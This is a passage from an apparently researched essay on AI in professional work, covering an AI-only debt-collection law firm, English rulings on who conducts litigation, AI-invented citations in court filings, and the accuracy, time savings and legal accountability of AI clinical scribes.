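The leading rulings concern form letters and databases rather than language models, but their questions about information, time and judgement would apply equally to a letter drafted by AI. The risk of misleading people is probably greater with AI. A form letter is recognisable as one, but a model can mention the delivery date and answer the excuse the recipient gave by email, which gives her more reason to believe that a lawyer has read her file. Telling her that AI wrote the letter would not tell her whether one has, because a lawyer may have checked the draft line by line or never opened it. The statement in *Greco* is more useful because it tells her whether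 a lawyer has considered her case.

### How Garfield pursues a debt

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. The firm chases unpaid invoices of £10,000 or less for businesses and, if necessary, takes the debtor to the small claims court. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, founded it with Daniel Long, a quantum physicist. Young got the idea from his brother-in-law, a plumber who usually wrote off unpaid bills because chasing them through the courts cost too much.

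Suppose an electrician, Owen, believes that a café owner, Leila, owes him £480. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how he could pursue the money using Garfield, the firm's AI system. Owen uploads his invoice, and the contract if there is one. Garfield checks whether the claim is too old and whether company records suggest that Leila can pay. Owen then chooses between a polite reminder for £2 and a letter before action for £7.50, which warns Leila that he will sue. He reviews the facts in the letter before it goes out, and the letter makes clear that Garfield is an AI system.

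If she replies, the software asks Owen about her reasons and drafts a response. It can then file a claim, request judgment if she ignores the claim, answer her defence, and prepare the documents and written argument for a trial. Owen has to approve each step.

The SRA authorised the firm after an eight-month process in which it sought reassurance about quality checks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also required closer oversight of the first claims. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and the firm must carry insurance. The software may not propose case law, because language models tend to invent it.

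The restriction on case law is sensible, and small debt claims seldom depend on precedent anyway, but they do depend on facts. Suppose Leila paid the £480 in March, but Owen's bookkeeper recorded the payment under another customer. The invoice is genuine and still shows as unpaid, so neither the software nor a solicitor reading the letter would detect the mistake. Owen might, if he checked his bank statements before approving the letter. His approval is therefore the main check on the facts, while the solicitor's review mostly protects against errors of law.

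That approval could become much weaker when businesses send letters in bulk. In July 2026, Garfield's listing (2026) in the app store of Xero, an accounting program, advertised that Garfield would read a business's overdue invoices automatically and let staff "bulk-create claims" from them. A bookkeeper who ticks 200 invoices has approved 200 letters, but probably without checking that each invoice is really unpaid. The listing also includes the phrase "No solicitor needed". Owen does not need to hire one, but the phrase may obscure the fact that a solicitor is answerable for the letters.

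### Two minutes of a solicitor's time

In autumn 2025 a solicitor, then Young himself, checked every document before it went out. He told Legal Futures, in *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, that he would recruit more solicitors if there were too many documents for him to check. At launch he had planned to move eventually to "risk-based sampling", which means reading only some of the documents, mainly the riskier ones.

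The likely reason is price. At a firm that charges £225 an hour for a trainee, £7.50 buys two minutes of the trainee's time and £2 buys about half a minute. Two minutes is enough to notice a wrong date or an absurd sum, but not to read a contract and a chain of emails. Garfield can spend longer on some letters if its fees from court claims cover the cost, but it could not read every file closely at these prices.

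Checking a random sample of letters can miss rare faults. If one letter in ten has a fault, a solicitor who reads 30 at random has a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one faulty letter. If the fault affects one letter in a hundred, that chance falls to 26 per cent, and the solicitor would have to read about 300 letters to raise it to 95 per cent. It would therefore make sense to read every letter where the recipient has disputed the debt, the invoice is old or the sum is unusual, and to sample the rest.

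### What Garfield has achieved

On 14 May 2026 Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance HR consultant and customer of Garfield, won a contested trial at Wandsworth County Court. She had sued a client for £7,000, and the client had counterclaimed. According to Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*, Garfield prepared all the papers, including four witness statements, and a human barrister, Dominic Li, argued the case for three hours. The outcome depended on the terms of an oral agreement. The judge awarded Taquidir the full sum and dismissed the counterclaim. Li praised the preparation but called the advocacy "a fundamentally human exercise".

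The firm promoted this as the first trial won with the support of a regulated AI lawyer. The assistant told a Law Gazette journalist that it was not a lawyer when asked why it had become one.

By June 2026, customers had started more than 600 claims on the platform, and the firm said it had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 in just over a year. That is roughly £800 per claim, and few lawyers would pursue a debt that small. Young also said that 70 to 80 per cent of letters before action lead to payment or some other resolution, but he described this as common across law firms, so it doesn't show that Garfield's letters are better than anyone else's.

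It also doesn't show how many of the debts were real. If Leila can't find proof that she paid in March, she may pay the £480 again to avoid going to court, and Garfield would count her payment as a success. The firm could learn more by tracking how often recipients dispute a debt and how often its customers then drop the claim. It could also contact a random sample of people who paid without replying.

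The one public comparison with a lawyer had mixed results. For a Channel 4 documentary in 2025, Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared court papers for a builder who was owed £4,500. The trainee's papers took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax, while Garfield's took less than ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know who had prepared which papers, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information, and thought a judge would have had to ask "quite a few questions" about Garfield's. The builder said he would choose the AI because of the price. This was a single case with a single assessor, and the software may well have improved since.

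### Who is conducting the litigation?

In English law only authorised people, such as solicitors, may "carry on the conduct of litigation", and it is a crime for anyone else to do so. *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* began when the law firm sued two former clients over unpaid fees. An unauthorised employee of another firm handled much of the claim under a solicitor's supervision. In September 2025 Mr Justice Sheldon ruled that such employees could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under supervision. Thousands of experienced clerks and legal executives had been conducting litigation under supervision before the ruling.

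Some lawyers wondered whether the ruling would also stop firms like Garfield. Young argued that software is not a "person" under the Act and so cannot conduct litigation. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, was less confident and warned in guidance that the use of AI to make key decisions in a case "remains unresolved" (quoted in Legal Futures' *Law Society calls for urgent SRA advice on impact of Mazur*).

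The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026 in *Julia Mazur & Ors v Chartered Institute of Legal Executives*. Sir Colin Birss, who had earlier praised Garfield's technology, distinguished doing the tasks from carrying on the litigation, which means directing and controlling the tasks and taking responsibility for them. An unauthorised employee may therefore do any of the tasks for a solicitor who keeps that responsibility and supervises properly. Birss rejected the argument that a solicitor must approve every claim before a clerk starts it. For routine work, holding regular meetings and checking a sample of the work may be enough.

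The judges also listed work that probably does not count as conducting litigation, including anything before a claim starts and correspondence with the other side. Nobody had disputed these items, so the list has less authority than a ruling on a contested point. If the list is right, Garfield's reminders and letters before action fall outside the offence, although the firm's solicitors remain professionally responsible for them.

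The judgment's summary and conclusions are about people, so applying them to software requires an inference. If a solicitor may let a clerk file routine debt claims and read only a sample, the Act seems unlikely to forbid the solicitor to use a program for the same work. But supervision partly involves talking to the clerk, who can mention that a customer's story seemed odd. A solicitor using a program has to build in a way for it to raise such concerns, for instance by making it stop whenever a recipient claims to have paid. Lady Justice Andrews added that the question in each case is whether the unauthorised person is "in truth" acting for the authorised one. A solicitor who could neither explain how the software chooses which claims to file nor stop it would struggle to show that they direct and control the litigation.

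Young's argument that software is not a person also has a limit, because the company running the program is a legal person and could commit the offence even if the program can't. This matters little for Garfield, which has authorisation and solicitors, but it could matter a great deal for a company that has neither and files claims for people who represent themselves. Earlier cases that Birss discussed established that such people may conduct their own litigation but can't delegate it to an unauthorised business. The company would have to show that it was doing only mechanical work, like a courier who delivers a claim form.

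### Invented citations

Courts have had more trouble with AI that lawyers and litigants use for research. In June 2025, the High Court in London dealt with two cases together in *Ayinde*. In one, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against the London Borough of Haringey. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had used AI tools for the research, and his solicitor had relied on that research without checking it. The judges referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that lawyers who put false material before a court could face contempt proceedings.

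In the second case, the client did the legal research and the lawyer put his name to it, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Either lawyer could have found the problem by looking up the cited cases, which takes a few minutes each and no special knowledge of AI.

Courts continue to find invented cases in papers drafted with AI. Global News' *Quebec man must pay $1K over using fake AI-generated legal cases* reported that in August 2026 a court ordered a man in Quebec to pay $1,000 for citing four nonexistent decisions, two of them supposedly from the Supreme Court of Canada. In England, Mason wrote in *Training officers of the court in the age of AI* that barely a week passed without another judgment admonishing a lawyer or litigant. Mason singles out *Cork v Smith*, from May 2026, because the party at fault was not an individual, which worried law firm leaders. If judges hold organisations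 responsible, a firm can't treat each invented case as one careless employee's mistake.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the best-known database of these incidents. It collects decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held more than 500 cases by November 2025 and has grown since. The cases involve people without lawyers as well as professionals.

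The count does not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many court papers people have written with AI. When the list reached 500 entries, they would have represented 1 per cent of 50,000 such papers, but only 0.01 per cent of five million. The list also leaves out invented material that nobody noticed and cases that settled before a judge read the papers. It can grow because more people use AI, because opponents have learned to check, or because judges now write about incidents they once dealt with quietly. To estimate the rate, researchers could have a program look up every citation in a random sample of court filings. The sample should include filings from before 2022, since people also misquoted cases without AI, as the Canadian refugee tribunal apparently did in *Horvath*.

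New Law Journal's *NLJ this week* (February 2026) repeated the courts' warning from *Ayinde* that generative AI tools "are not capable of conducting reliable legal research". That warning concerned the free chatbots of the time. Models have improved greatly since then, and a tool connected to a database of judgments can confirm that a case exists. A lawyer still has to read the case, because it may not support the argument, and an opponent will find that harder to spot than an invented case.

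### What professional rules require

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. It is advisory, but state regulators draw on it. The main duties are:

- Lawyers must understand what a tool can and cannot do, and check its output as closely as the tool and the task require.
- They must protect confidential information, and get the client's informed consent before putting it into a tool that may learn from it. A standard clause in the client's contract is not enough.
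- They must tell clients about the use of AI when it matters, for example when the output will influence an important decision in the case.
- They must not put false statements or invented authorities before a court, and must correct any they have already submitted.
- Managers must set policies and supervise the people who use the tools.
- Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the hours they actually work, including time spent checking the output, and not for time the tool saved.

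The rule on fees deserves more attention because lawyers who charge a fixed price earn more by checking less, whereas under hourly billing a quick draft earns them less. Garfield charges a fixed £7.50 for its letter, so the letter's quality depends on the firm's review policy and on what the SRA can find out about it.

British regulators have since turned to supervision. The SRA issued guidance on effective supervision in June 2026, and the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, has published guidance on AI, according to the legal blogger gexall (2026). People who represent themselves have no such regulator, but they have duties to the court. In September 2026 a judge dealt with a litigant's "skeleton argument", which is meant to be a short outline of a case. ChatGPT had drafted it, and it ran to 132,000 words. gexall reports that the litigant remained responsible for it and had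 to comply with the rules. It would take more than seven hours to read, and the other side may have had to pay a lawyer to read it.

### Four documents and what a lawyer has to defend

The amount of checking a document gets should depend on how much it could harm the person who relies on it. The table grades four common types of document.

| Document | What the lawyer must be able to defend | Reasonable review |
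|---|---|---|
| Payment reminder | The name, sum and due date are right, and the client has no record of payment | An automatic comparison with the client's accounts |
| Letter before action | The facts support a legal claim against this person, the sum and interest are right, and the client is prepared to sue | A lawyer reads disputed or unusual cases and samples the rest |
| Settlement offer | The client understands and has authorised the terms, and the figure reflects the strength of the case | A lawyer who knows the evidence considers each offer |
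| Advice to a client | Why this course is better than the alternatives, given the documents and the law | A lawyer considers each case and can explain the advice without the software |

A reminder contains no legal argument, and Leila can answer it by sending her bank statement. But a reminder on a law firm's letterhead may lead her to think that a lawyer has considered the debt, which was the problem in *Clomon*. The simplest solution is to send reminders in Owen's name.

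Which?'s *Letter before making a small claims court claim* explains that a letter before action must summarise the facts, show how the sender calculated the sum, include the key documents and set a reasonable deadline. These details let Leila see that Owen is demanding money for the job she paid for in March. She can then reply with the parts she disagrees with, or make her own claim if his wiring was faulty. Software is good at assembling such a letter, but a lawyer must still be able to say why the claim is sound. American courts found it insufficient to answer that the client's accounts show the sum as overdue.

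Whether to accept a settlement offer depends on the estimated chance of winning in court, and that estimate is easy to hide. Suppose a freelancer claims £5,000, expects to spend £400 she won't get back, and has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Going to court is worth about £2,600 to her on average, so she should probably accept an offer of £2,800. If her chance is 75 per cent, court is worth about £3,350 and she should refuse. A program can do this arithmetic, but the lawyer has to defend the 60 per cent. In a dispute over an oral agreement, like Taquidir's, that figure depends heavily on how believable each witness will be.

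Advice needs the most care of the four, though it may be the shortest. An opponent has every reason to look for mistakes in a letter before action, but usually only the client reads the advice, and she asked for it because she didn't know the answer. If the software wrongly predicts that the counterclaim will probably succeed, Taquidir may drop a good case, and no court will ever see the error.

### Cheaper claims and the people who receive them

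Many of these creditors would otherwise have no lawyer. In a speech in May, Briggs (2026), a Supreme Court judge, recalled finding ten years earlier that the main weakness of English civil justice was very poor access for small and moderate claims, because lawyers cost too much relative to the sums at stake. The trainee's £1,080 bill for the builder's court papers would be more than twice what Leila supposedly owes Owen. Even solicitors have this problem. Legal Futures' *Lawyers using AI law firm to recover their debts* reports that 60 per cent of the law firms using Garfield were chasing their own unpaid bills.

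A creditor with a small claim would realistically either write the letter themselves or give up, so it makes little sense to compare Garfield with a careful solicitor. A rule that a lawyer must study every file would mostly protect debtors who do owe the money, at the expense of creditors such as plumbers and freelancers.

Young argues that recipients benefit too, because they get properly presented claims instead of confused ones from people without lawyers. That is plausible when the claim is right, but cheap letters also make it worthwhile for businesses to pursue doubtful invoices they would once have let go, and the recipients often have no lawyer either. Courts will not catch most of the mistakes, because defendants contest only about 2 to 5 per cent of cases, according to official statistics Young cites. If Leila overlooks the claim form or is too anxious to open it, Owen can get a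 judgment against her without any judge examining whether she paid, and that judgment may damage her credit record.

On balance, it makes sense to automate reminders and routine letters before action, as long as a recipient can easily stop the process. A letter could include the invoice, ask whether the recipient has already paid, and name a solicitor who will read her answer. If she disputes the debt, the software should not file a claim until that solicitor has looked at her evidence. Most recipients wouldn't dispute the debt, so the review would add little to the average cost of a letter. Before asking for a judgment against someone who has never replied, the firm could also have the client search the bank account for the missing payment, which would have turned up the £480 in Leila's case.

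## Clinical notes drafted by AI scribes

An ambient scribe is software that records a conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the medical note. A doctor who doubts the draft often has only her memory of the visit to check it against, unlike a solicitor, who can check an AI-drafted letter against the invoice and the contract. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) cites a directory that listed more than 88 ambient scribes in August 2025, up from 40 sixteen months earlier.

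### From the conversation to the signature

The doctor starts a recording, usually on a phone, and talks to the patient as normal. Speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript. A language model then selects what seems clinically relevant and arranges it under standard headings: what the patient reported, what the doctor observed, what the doctor thinks is wrong and what should happen next. The doctor reads the draft, edits it and signs it. *How Should We Think About Ambient Listening and Transcription Technologies’ Influences* (Gerke and Simon, 2025) reports that some early products sent the recording and draft to company staff for checking before the doctor saw the draft, but newer ones skip that step.

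With older dictation software, the doctor composed the sentences and the program typed them. An AI scribe also selects what belongs in the note, and *For the record*, a review of the technology, points out that this selection is a matter of judgement.

Mistakes can enter at either stage. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language cardiology clinic where the software turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or plant care, an error any doctor would notice. The clinic also found "Advice: continue chemotherapy" in a draft after a patient had only described an earlier cancer. A tired cardiologist could easily miss that error, because such sentences appear in real notes.

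### An examination that never took place

For *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. Two of the scribes wrote up telephone calls as if the doctor had examined the patient. In one call the doctor said she would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note recorded a physical examination, describing the rash.

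Suppose a patient, Ruth, phones her clinic about back pain. The doctor asks whether she can move both feet, and she says yes. The AI scribe writes "normal movement and strength in both feet" under examination findings, and the doctor signs the note.

Three weeks later Ruth's left foot is dragging. A second doctor reads the note and concludes the weakness is new, although nobody had tested her strength during the call. He might order an urgent scan or, if the weakness is slight, trust the earlier finding and send her home. A billing clerk may assume from the recorded examination that Ruth came in, and charge for an office visit. Her insurer may refuse a scan because the record shows no nerve damage. If she claims disability benefit, the official will read that a doctor found her strength normal in March.

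If Ruth ends up with permanent damage and sues, the sentence supports the doctor's defence that there was nothing to find. But if Ruth's lawyer gets the phone log, the doctor will have to explain why she signed a note recording an examination she could not have done, and a jury may then doubt the rest of her notes.

### Minutes saved and relief reported

Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles ran one of the first randomised trials of AI scribes, reported in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). They assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to spend two months using Microsoft's DAX Copilot, using its rival Nabla, or writing notes as usual. Doctors with Nabla cut their time per note by 9.5 per cent relative to the control group. With DAX the difference was 1.7 per cent, which could easily be chance.

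UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that doctors in the Nabla group went from 4 minutes 30 seconds per note to 3 minutes 49 seconds. That is a fall of 41 seconds, but the control group also got 18 seconds faster. Nabla therefore saved about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes over a day of 20 notes. The doctors used Nabla in only 29.5 per cent of visits, so the saving in those visits may have been more than a minute.

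Doctors in both scribe groups reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload. On a scale of 0 to 400, task load fell by 39.9 points with DAX and 31.7 with Nabla, compared with the control group. DAX saved no clear amount of time, yet doctors given it reported at least as much relief as those given Nabla. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing one, even when it takes as long. The doctors also knew whether they had been given a scribe, so they may have felt better partly because they expected to.

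*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a 24-week trial at the University of Wisconsin in which 66 clinicians got a scribe made by Abridge in three waves of 21 to 23 people, in random order. Burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, while professional fulfilment did not rise significantly. Time in notes fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, and removing extreme values barely changed that result. Work outside working hours appeared to fall by half an hour, but without the top 3 per cent of observations the drop was about 11 minutes (0.19 hours) and no longer significant. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* credits the tool with saving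 30 minutes of documentation a day, which is closer to the half-hour result that depended on extreme values than to the 22 minutes saved in notes.

Larger, non-randomised evidence points to a similarly modest saving. Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes at five American academic centres with others who did not. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. They saw about half an extra patient a week, but their after-hours work did not fall significantly, according to MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter* (2026). Human scribes may save more time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that they cut documentation time by 36 per cent in two emergency departments, though the setting was very different.

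The strongest claims that scribes reduce burnout come from weaker study designs. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* compared volunteers' answers before and after 30 days with a scribe, and found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rated the certainty of the evidence on scribes as limited, and its prediction intervals for burnout include the possibility of no effect in a new setting. Relief for doctors is worth having even if it saves no time, but it isn't a reason for a hospital to budget for extra appointments.

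The trials provide very little evidence about safety. UCLA's doctors reported one mild adverse event across roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe, and said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". In a case like Ruth's, the harm comes weeks later, under another doctor's care, so a two-month trial that relies on the first doctor to report problems would probably never record it.

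### How many notes are wrong

Three studies show how much the measured quality of AI-drafted notes depends on who assesses them and what they count. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked doctors at the University of California, Davis to assess drafts from their own clinics. Draper and colleagues played eight acted consultations to seven commercial products and compared the resulting notes with a transcript. Fox and colleagues used an AI model to search for possible errors and discard those it classed as unimportant. They then had the same model and one from another company try to refute each remaining error, used a third model to settle disagreements, and counted only the errors that survived.

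| | Taylor and colleagues | Draper and colleagues | Fox and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 356 drafts from real visits in 2024 | 56 summaries of acted consultations, 2024–25 | 565 notes on recorded or scripted consultations, 2026 |
| Omissions | In 18% of notes | 83.8% of errors | In 15.4% of notes; 23.1% of findings |
| Inventions | In 11.5% of notes | 7.8% of errors | 29.3% of findings |
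| Other errors | Misattributed or wrongly included details in 9.3% of notes | Facts that contradict the audio, 8.3% of errors | Wrong content, 33.5% of findings |
| Serious errors | 5.3% of notes, rated 4 or 5 out of 5 by the treating doctor | About 7% of errors, rated 4 or 5 out of 5 by four doctors | 77% of graded findings, under a written rubric |

At Davis, a rating of 5 meant potential for serious and imminent harm. The errors rated 4 or 5 included an instruction nobody had proposed, to start aspirin for ankle pain, and the omission of a CT scan the doctor had discussed. Doctors used the scribe for 7,545 notes during the pilot. If 5.3 per cent of all those drafts had such an error, about 400 patients depended on a doctor to catch it.

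Omissions are common and usually minor. In the British study only 5.3 per cent of them were serious, compared with 18.8 per cent of inventions, but there were so many that they still made up 60 per cent of the serious errors. They are also harder to find than inventions, because a doctor can check each sentence in a draft against her memory, but to find an omission she has to recall the whole visit. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues that this brings back part of the work the scribe was supposed to remove. In its data the generated notes contained 36.9 separate claims on average, compared with 19.1 in the clinicians' notes, so the doctor also has more text to search.

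Fox and colleagues found at least one error in 31.3 per cent of notes. The figure is 24.8 per cent if invented names, sexes and dates are left out, since a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got those right. Two clinicians who checked samples upheld 32 of the 33 errors they saw. But they also accepted all 13 possible errors that the study had rejected and mixed into the samples, so either the count is too low or clinicians tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check. The share of sampled notes with an error ranged from 28 to 97 per cent when the researchers varied the standard of proof. A hospital should therefore be wary of comparing two vendors' error rates unless the same people counted the errors in the same way.

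The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor-affiliated study in which doctors found invented content in 1.47 per cent of sentences. If those errors were spread at random, a 30-sentence note would have a 36 per cent chance of containing at least one.

### Do doctors catch the errors, and do they write better notes?

At Davis, doctors typically changed 9 per cent of the words in a draft, and they left 143 of 960 drafts untouched. About a third of the drafts they assessed had some fault. About 46 of the 143 untouched drafts would therefore have entered the record with a fault if doctors had left drafts unedited regardless of quality, but none would have if doctors had left only faultless drafts unedited. Individual doctors changed between 1.9 and 69.3 per cent of the words on average, which may reflect personal preference as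 much as care.

The assessed drafts don't show what clinicians catch before signing, because the doctors who assessed them had been asked to look for errors. Fox and colleagues didn't test this either. A hospital could measure it by keeping the recording, the draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits, and having someone other than the signing clinician compare all three. That would be much more informative than another error rate for drafts.

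Software can do some of the checking. On one benchmark that Fox and colleagues cite, an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2 per cent of the statements in hospital summaries. But the same group's companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), found that such checkers are poor at noticing what a note leaves out. This is a reason for caution about Wisconsin's quality scores, in which a language model gave the notes an average of 4.57 out of 5 for thoroughness, the category meant to detect major omissions.

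Human notes have faults too, and studies comparing them with AI notes disagree. Researchers at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, and 30 raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. The human notes scored higher in every case, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). For a patient with back pain, the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, The Hospitalist reports. Some of the recordings were deliberately difficult, with accents, background noise or masks, according to NEJM Clinician.

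*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments. The scribe scored 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians 34.6, although the clinicians were slightly more accurate. The clinicians in the veterans' study knew that someone would assess their notes, whereas a busy doctor may leave out a lot. The scoring scale is also not very reliable. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, two raters scored the same 220 emergency notes, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.07.

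A vendor's own study reported invented details in 31 per cent of its AI notes and 20 per cent of doctors' notes. If the second figure is even roughly right, requiring AI scribes to be flawless would hold them to a higher standard than patients' notes have ever met. But unlike an AI scribe, a doctor who writes "lungs clear" out of habit has decided to write it and can be asked why.

### Why signing differs from writing

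When a doctor writes that her patient Ruth has normal strength in both feet, later readers assume the doctor tested it. They cannot check what Ruth's strength was in March, so they rely on the note. By signing it, the doctor vouches for every sentence equally, including those she barely read. If the AI scribe made up the finding, readers are relying on an observation that nobody made.

Writing a note can also be part of making a diagnosis. A doctor who has to write why she thinks Ruth has a muscle strain must set out what fits that diagnosis, and may realise that she never asked about numbness. A fluent draft can hide that gap, much as a drafted ruling can hide from a judge that the reasoning for it does not hold up. The draft may also steer her diagnosis. Four of the seven products that Draper and colleagues tested proposed a diagnosis the clinician had not made, typically a benign enlarged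 prostate. One product that Fox and colleagues tested instead repeatedly left out the working diagnosis. Its note for a patient with suspected gastroenteritis listed the advice but not the reason for it.

The evidence that typing improves diagnosis is thin, however. The main trials measured time and wellbeing, not whether doctors reached the right conclusion. It is also easy to romanticise the old way of working. Before the Wisconsin trial, 56 of the 66 clinicians used templates and 12 already used scribes, so many signed notes were never careful essays. Doctors can reason aloud during the visit too, and a scribe rewards them for it by putting their reasoning in the draft. (Whether they lose the skill over years is a separate matter, on which colonoscopy offers better evidence.)

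The strongest reply is that a doctor who isn't typing can pay attention to the patient, and might notice what the note would otherwise have missed. Doctors do report being able to pay more attention. *With ambient AI, 93% of doctors can give patients "full attention"* (Berg, 2025) describes a survey at Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group. Patients in Wisconsin also described their clinicians as more present, but the researchers interviewed only 20 of the 856 people they invited, and those 20 may have been the keenest.

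*Ambient scribe in general practice*, a study with outside observers, was less encouraging. The tool saved 42.7 seconds of documentation per consultation, but neither patients nor doctors perceived better communication, and patients' experience did not change. The notes became longer and recorded more signs and plans but fewer symptoms. On this evidence, a scribe probably makes the visit more pleasant for many doctors, but the benefit to patients remains unproven.

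### Correcting the record

Ruth knows she was on the phone, so she can spot the invented examination if she sees the note. Gerke and Simon recommend that clinics make notes easy to read online and tell patients how to correct them, without making patients feel responsible for catching errors.

HIPAA's privacy rule, which is US federal law on health privacy, gives Ruth the right to get a copy of her record and ask for an amendment. The clinic has 60 days to answer and can take another 30 if it explains the delay. It may refuse if it considers the entry accurate and complete. Ruth can then submit a statement of disagreement, which the clinic must include with any future disclosure of the disputed entry. Under the GDPR, a European patient can have inaccurate personal data corrected, and the clinic normally has a month to respond. Both laws work better for correcting factual errors than for resolving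 disagreements about a doctor's judgement. Ruth can show that no examination took place, but a clinic can reasonably keep a diagnosis she disagrees with because it records what the doctor thought.

When a patient disputes a note, the clinic may have only her word against the doctor's signature. A recording of the visit would quickly settle the dispute, but many patients don't want one kept. Gerke and Simon imagine a patient who wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms, reluctantly agrees to be recorded, and then doesn't ask. They point out that destroying the audio protects privacy but means doctors must rely on memory when they check the note for errors. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the recording until the patient has had a few weeks to read the note, then delete it unless someone has disputed the note. The patient should be able to ask for earlier deletion.

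Doctors often copy text from one note into the next, so by then "normal strength in both feet" may also appear in a referral, a physiotherapist's assessment and the insurer's file. When an American clinic accepts an amendment, it must make reasonable efforts to inform the people Ruth names and anyone else it knows may rely on the error in a way that harms her. Under the GDPR, a clinic must tell everyone it shared the data with about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Neither duty guarantees that every copy gets corrected, but software could help find copies by searching the record for the same wording. The clinic should also keep the original entry, marked as wrong, because it explains why the second doctor acted as he did.

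To repair the practice, a clinic would need to find other patients like Ruth. It could search the notes from all its telephone visits for examination findings, which needs no advanced AI. Tracing a fault to one version of the software would be harder. Fox and colleagues could not get a version number from any of the three products, and Afshar and Baumann warn that a vendor can change its scribe without notice. Clinics could make version records a condition of purchase.

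### Who answers for the note

American law places few requirements on AI scribes. Gerke and Simon think a scribe is unlikely to count as a medical device if it transcribes without interpreting or analysing patient records, though a product that suggests a diagnosis seems to go beyond that. Federal transparency rules for some predictive software apply to developers rather than doctors. California requires providers to tell patients when AI wrote a clinical message, unless a doctor has read and reviewed it, but the rule doesn't cover notes. Doctors probably also have no general duty under informed-consent law to tell patients about the scribe.

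Recording is legally riskier because federal and state wiretapping laws may require the patient's consent. In *US v Hollern*, a chiropractor's patients had agreed to recordings for medical purposes, but he used them to teach other chiropractors how to sell long courses of treatment. He was convicted under the federal wiretapping law. The case concerned a clinician's use of recordings, so it offers little guidance on who is liable when a scribe's note describes an examination that never happened.

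The doctor who signed the note is the obvious person to blame for its errors, though she chose neither the AI scribe nor the length of her appointments. She may be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system she had little control over. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten doctors about medical AI in general. The doctors still regarded their own judgement as the best protection, but they worried about defaulting to the AI on a busy ward and were unsure how their documentation habits would need to change. A hospital that buys a scribe to fit in more patients should share the liability for errors that its doctors had no time to find.

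### Different care for different parts of a note

A clinic can let the software handle headings, spelling and layout without review. Scribes are also well suited to drafting the history, because it is mostly what the patient said aloud and the patient can check it afterwards. Medicines and allergies need more care. They accounted for the largest group of errors that Fox and colleagues found, including a halved painkiller dose and an aspirin allergy invented from an inaudible answer. A program could compare this part of the draft with the prescription record and highlight any differences for the doctor.

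Examination findings should stay blank unless the doctor states them, and the software should block that section for telephone calls. For tests and prescriptions, the software could check the plan against the orders placed. One scribe recorded a heart tracing as done before reception had booked it. That error could lead a later doctor to look for a result that doesn't exist, or a clerk to bill for the test. The doctor could also read the plan aloud before the patient leaves, so that the patient can object and the scribe has a clear statement to work from.

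The doctor's own words matter most in the assessment. Before she sees the draft, she could write or dictate a sentence or two on what she thinks is wrong and why. That might take 20 seconds, roughly the average time saved per note with Nabla at UCLA. It would hardly be worth the time for a routine repeat prescription, but it would be for Ruth, whose back pain could be a strain or a trapped nerve, because the doctor might realise as she wrote that she needed to see Ruth in person.

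## Colonoscopy with AI: what happens to skills that are used less

Whether doctors lose skills is easier to study in colonoscopy than in note-writing, because clinics already count what doctors find. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can slowly turn into cancer. Detection software draws a box on the video around anything that looks like a growth, but the doctor still steers the camera and decides what to remove.

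The usual measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Finding one adenoma in a patient counts the same as finding five. The rate matters because patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

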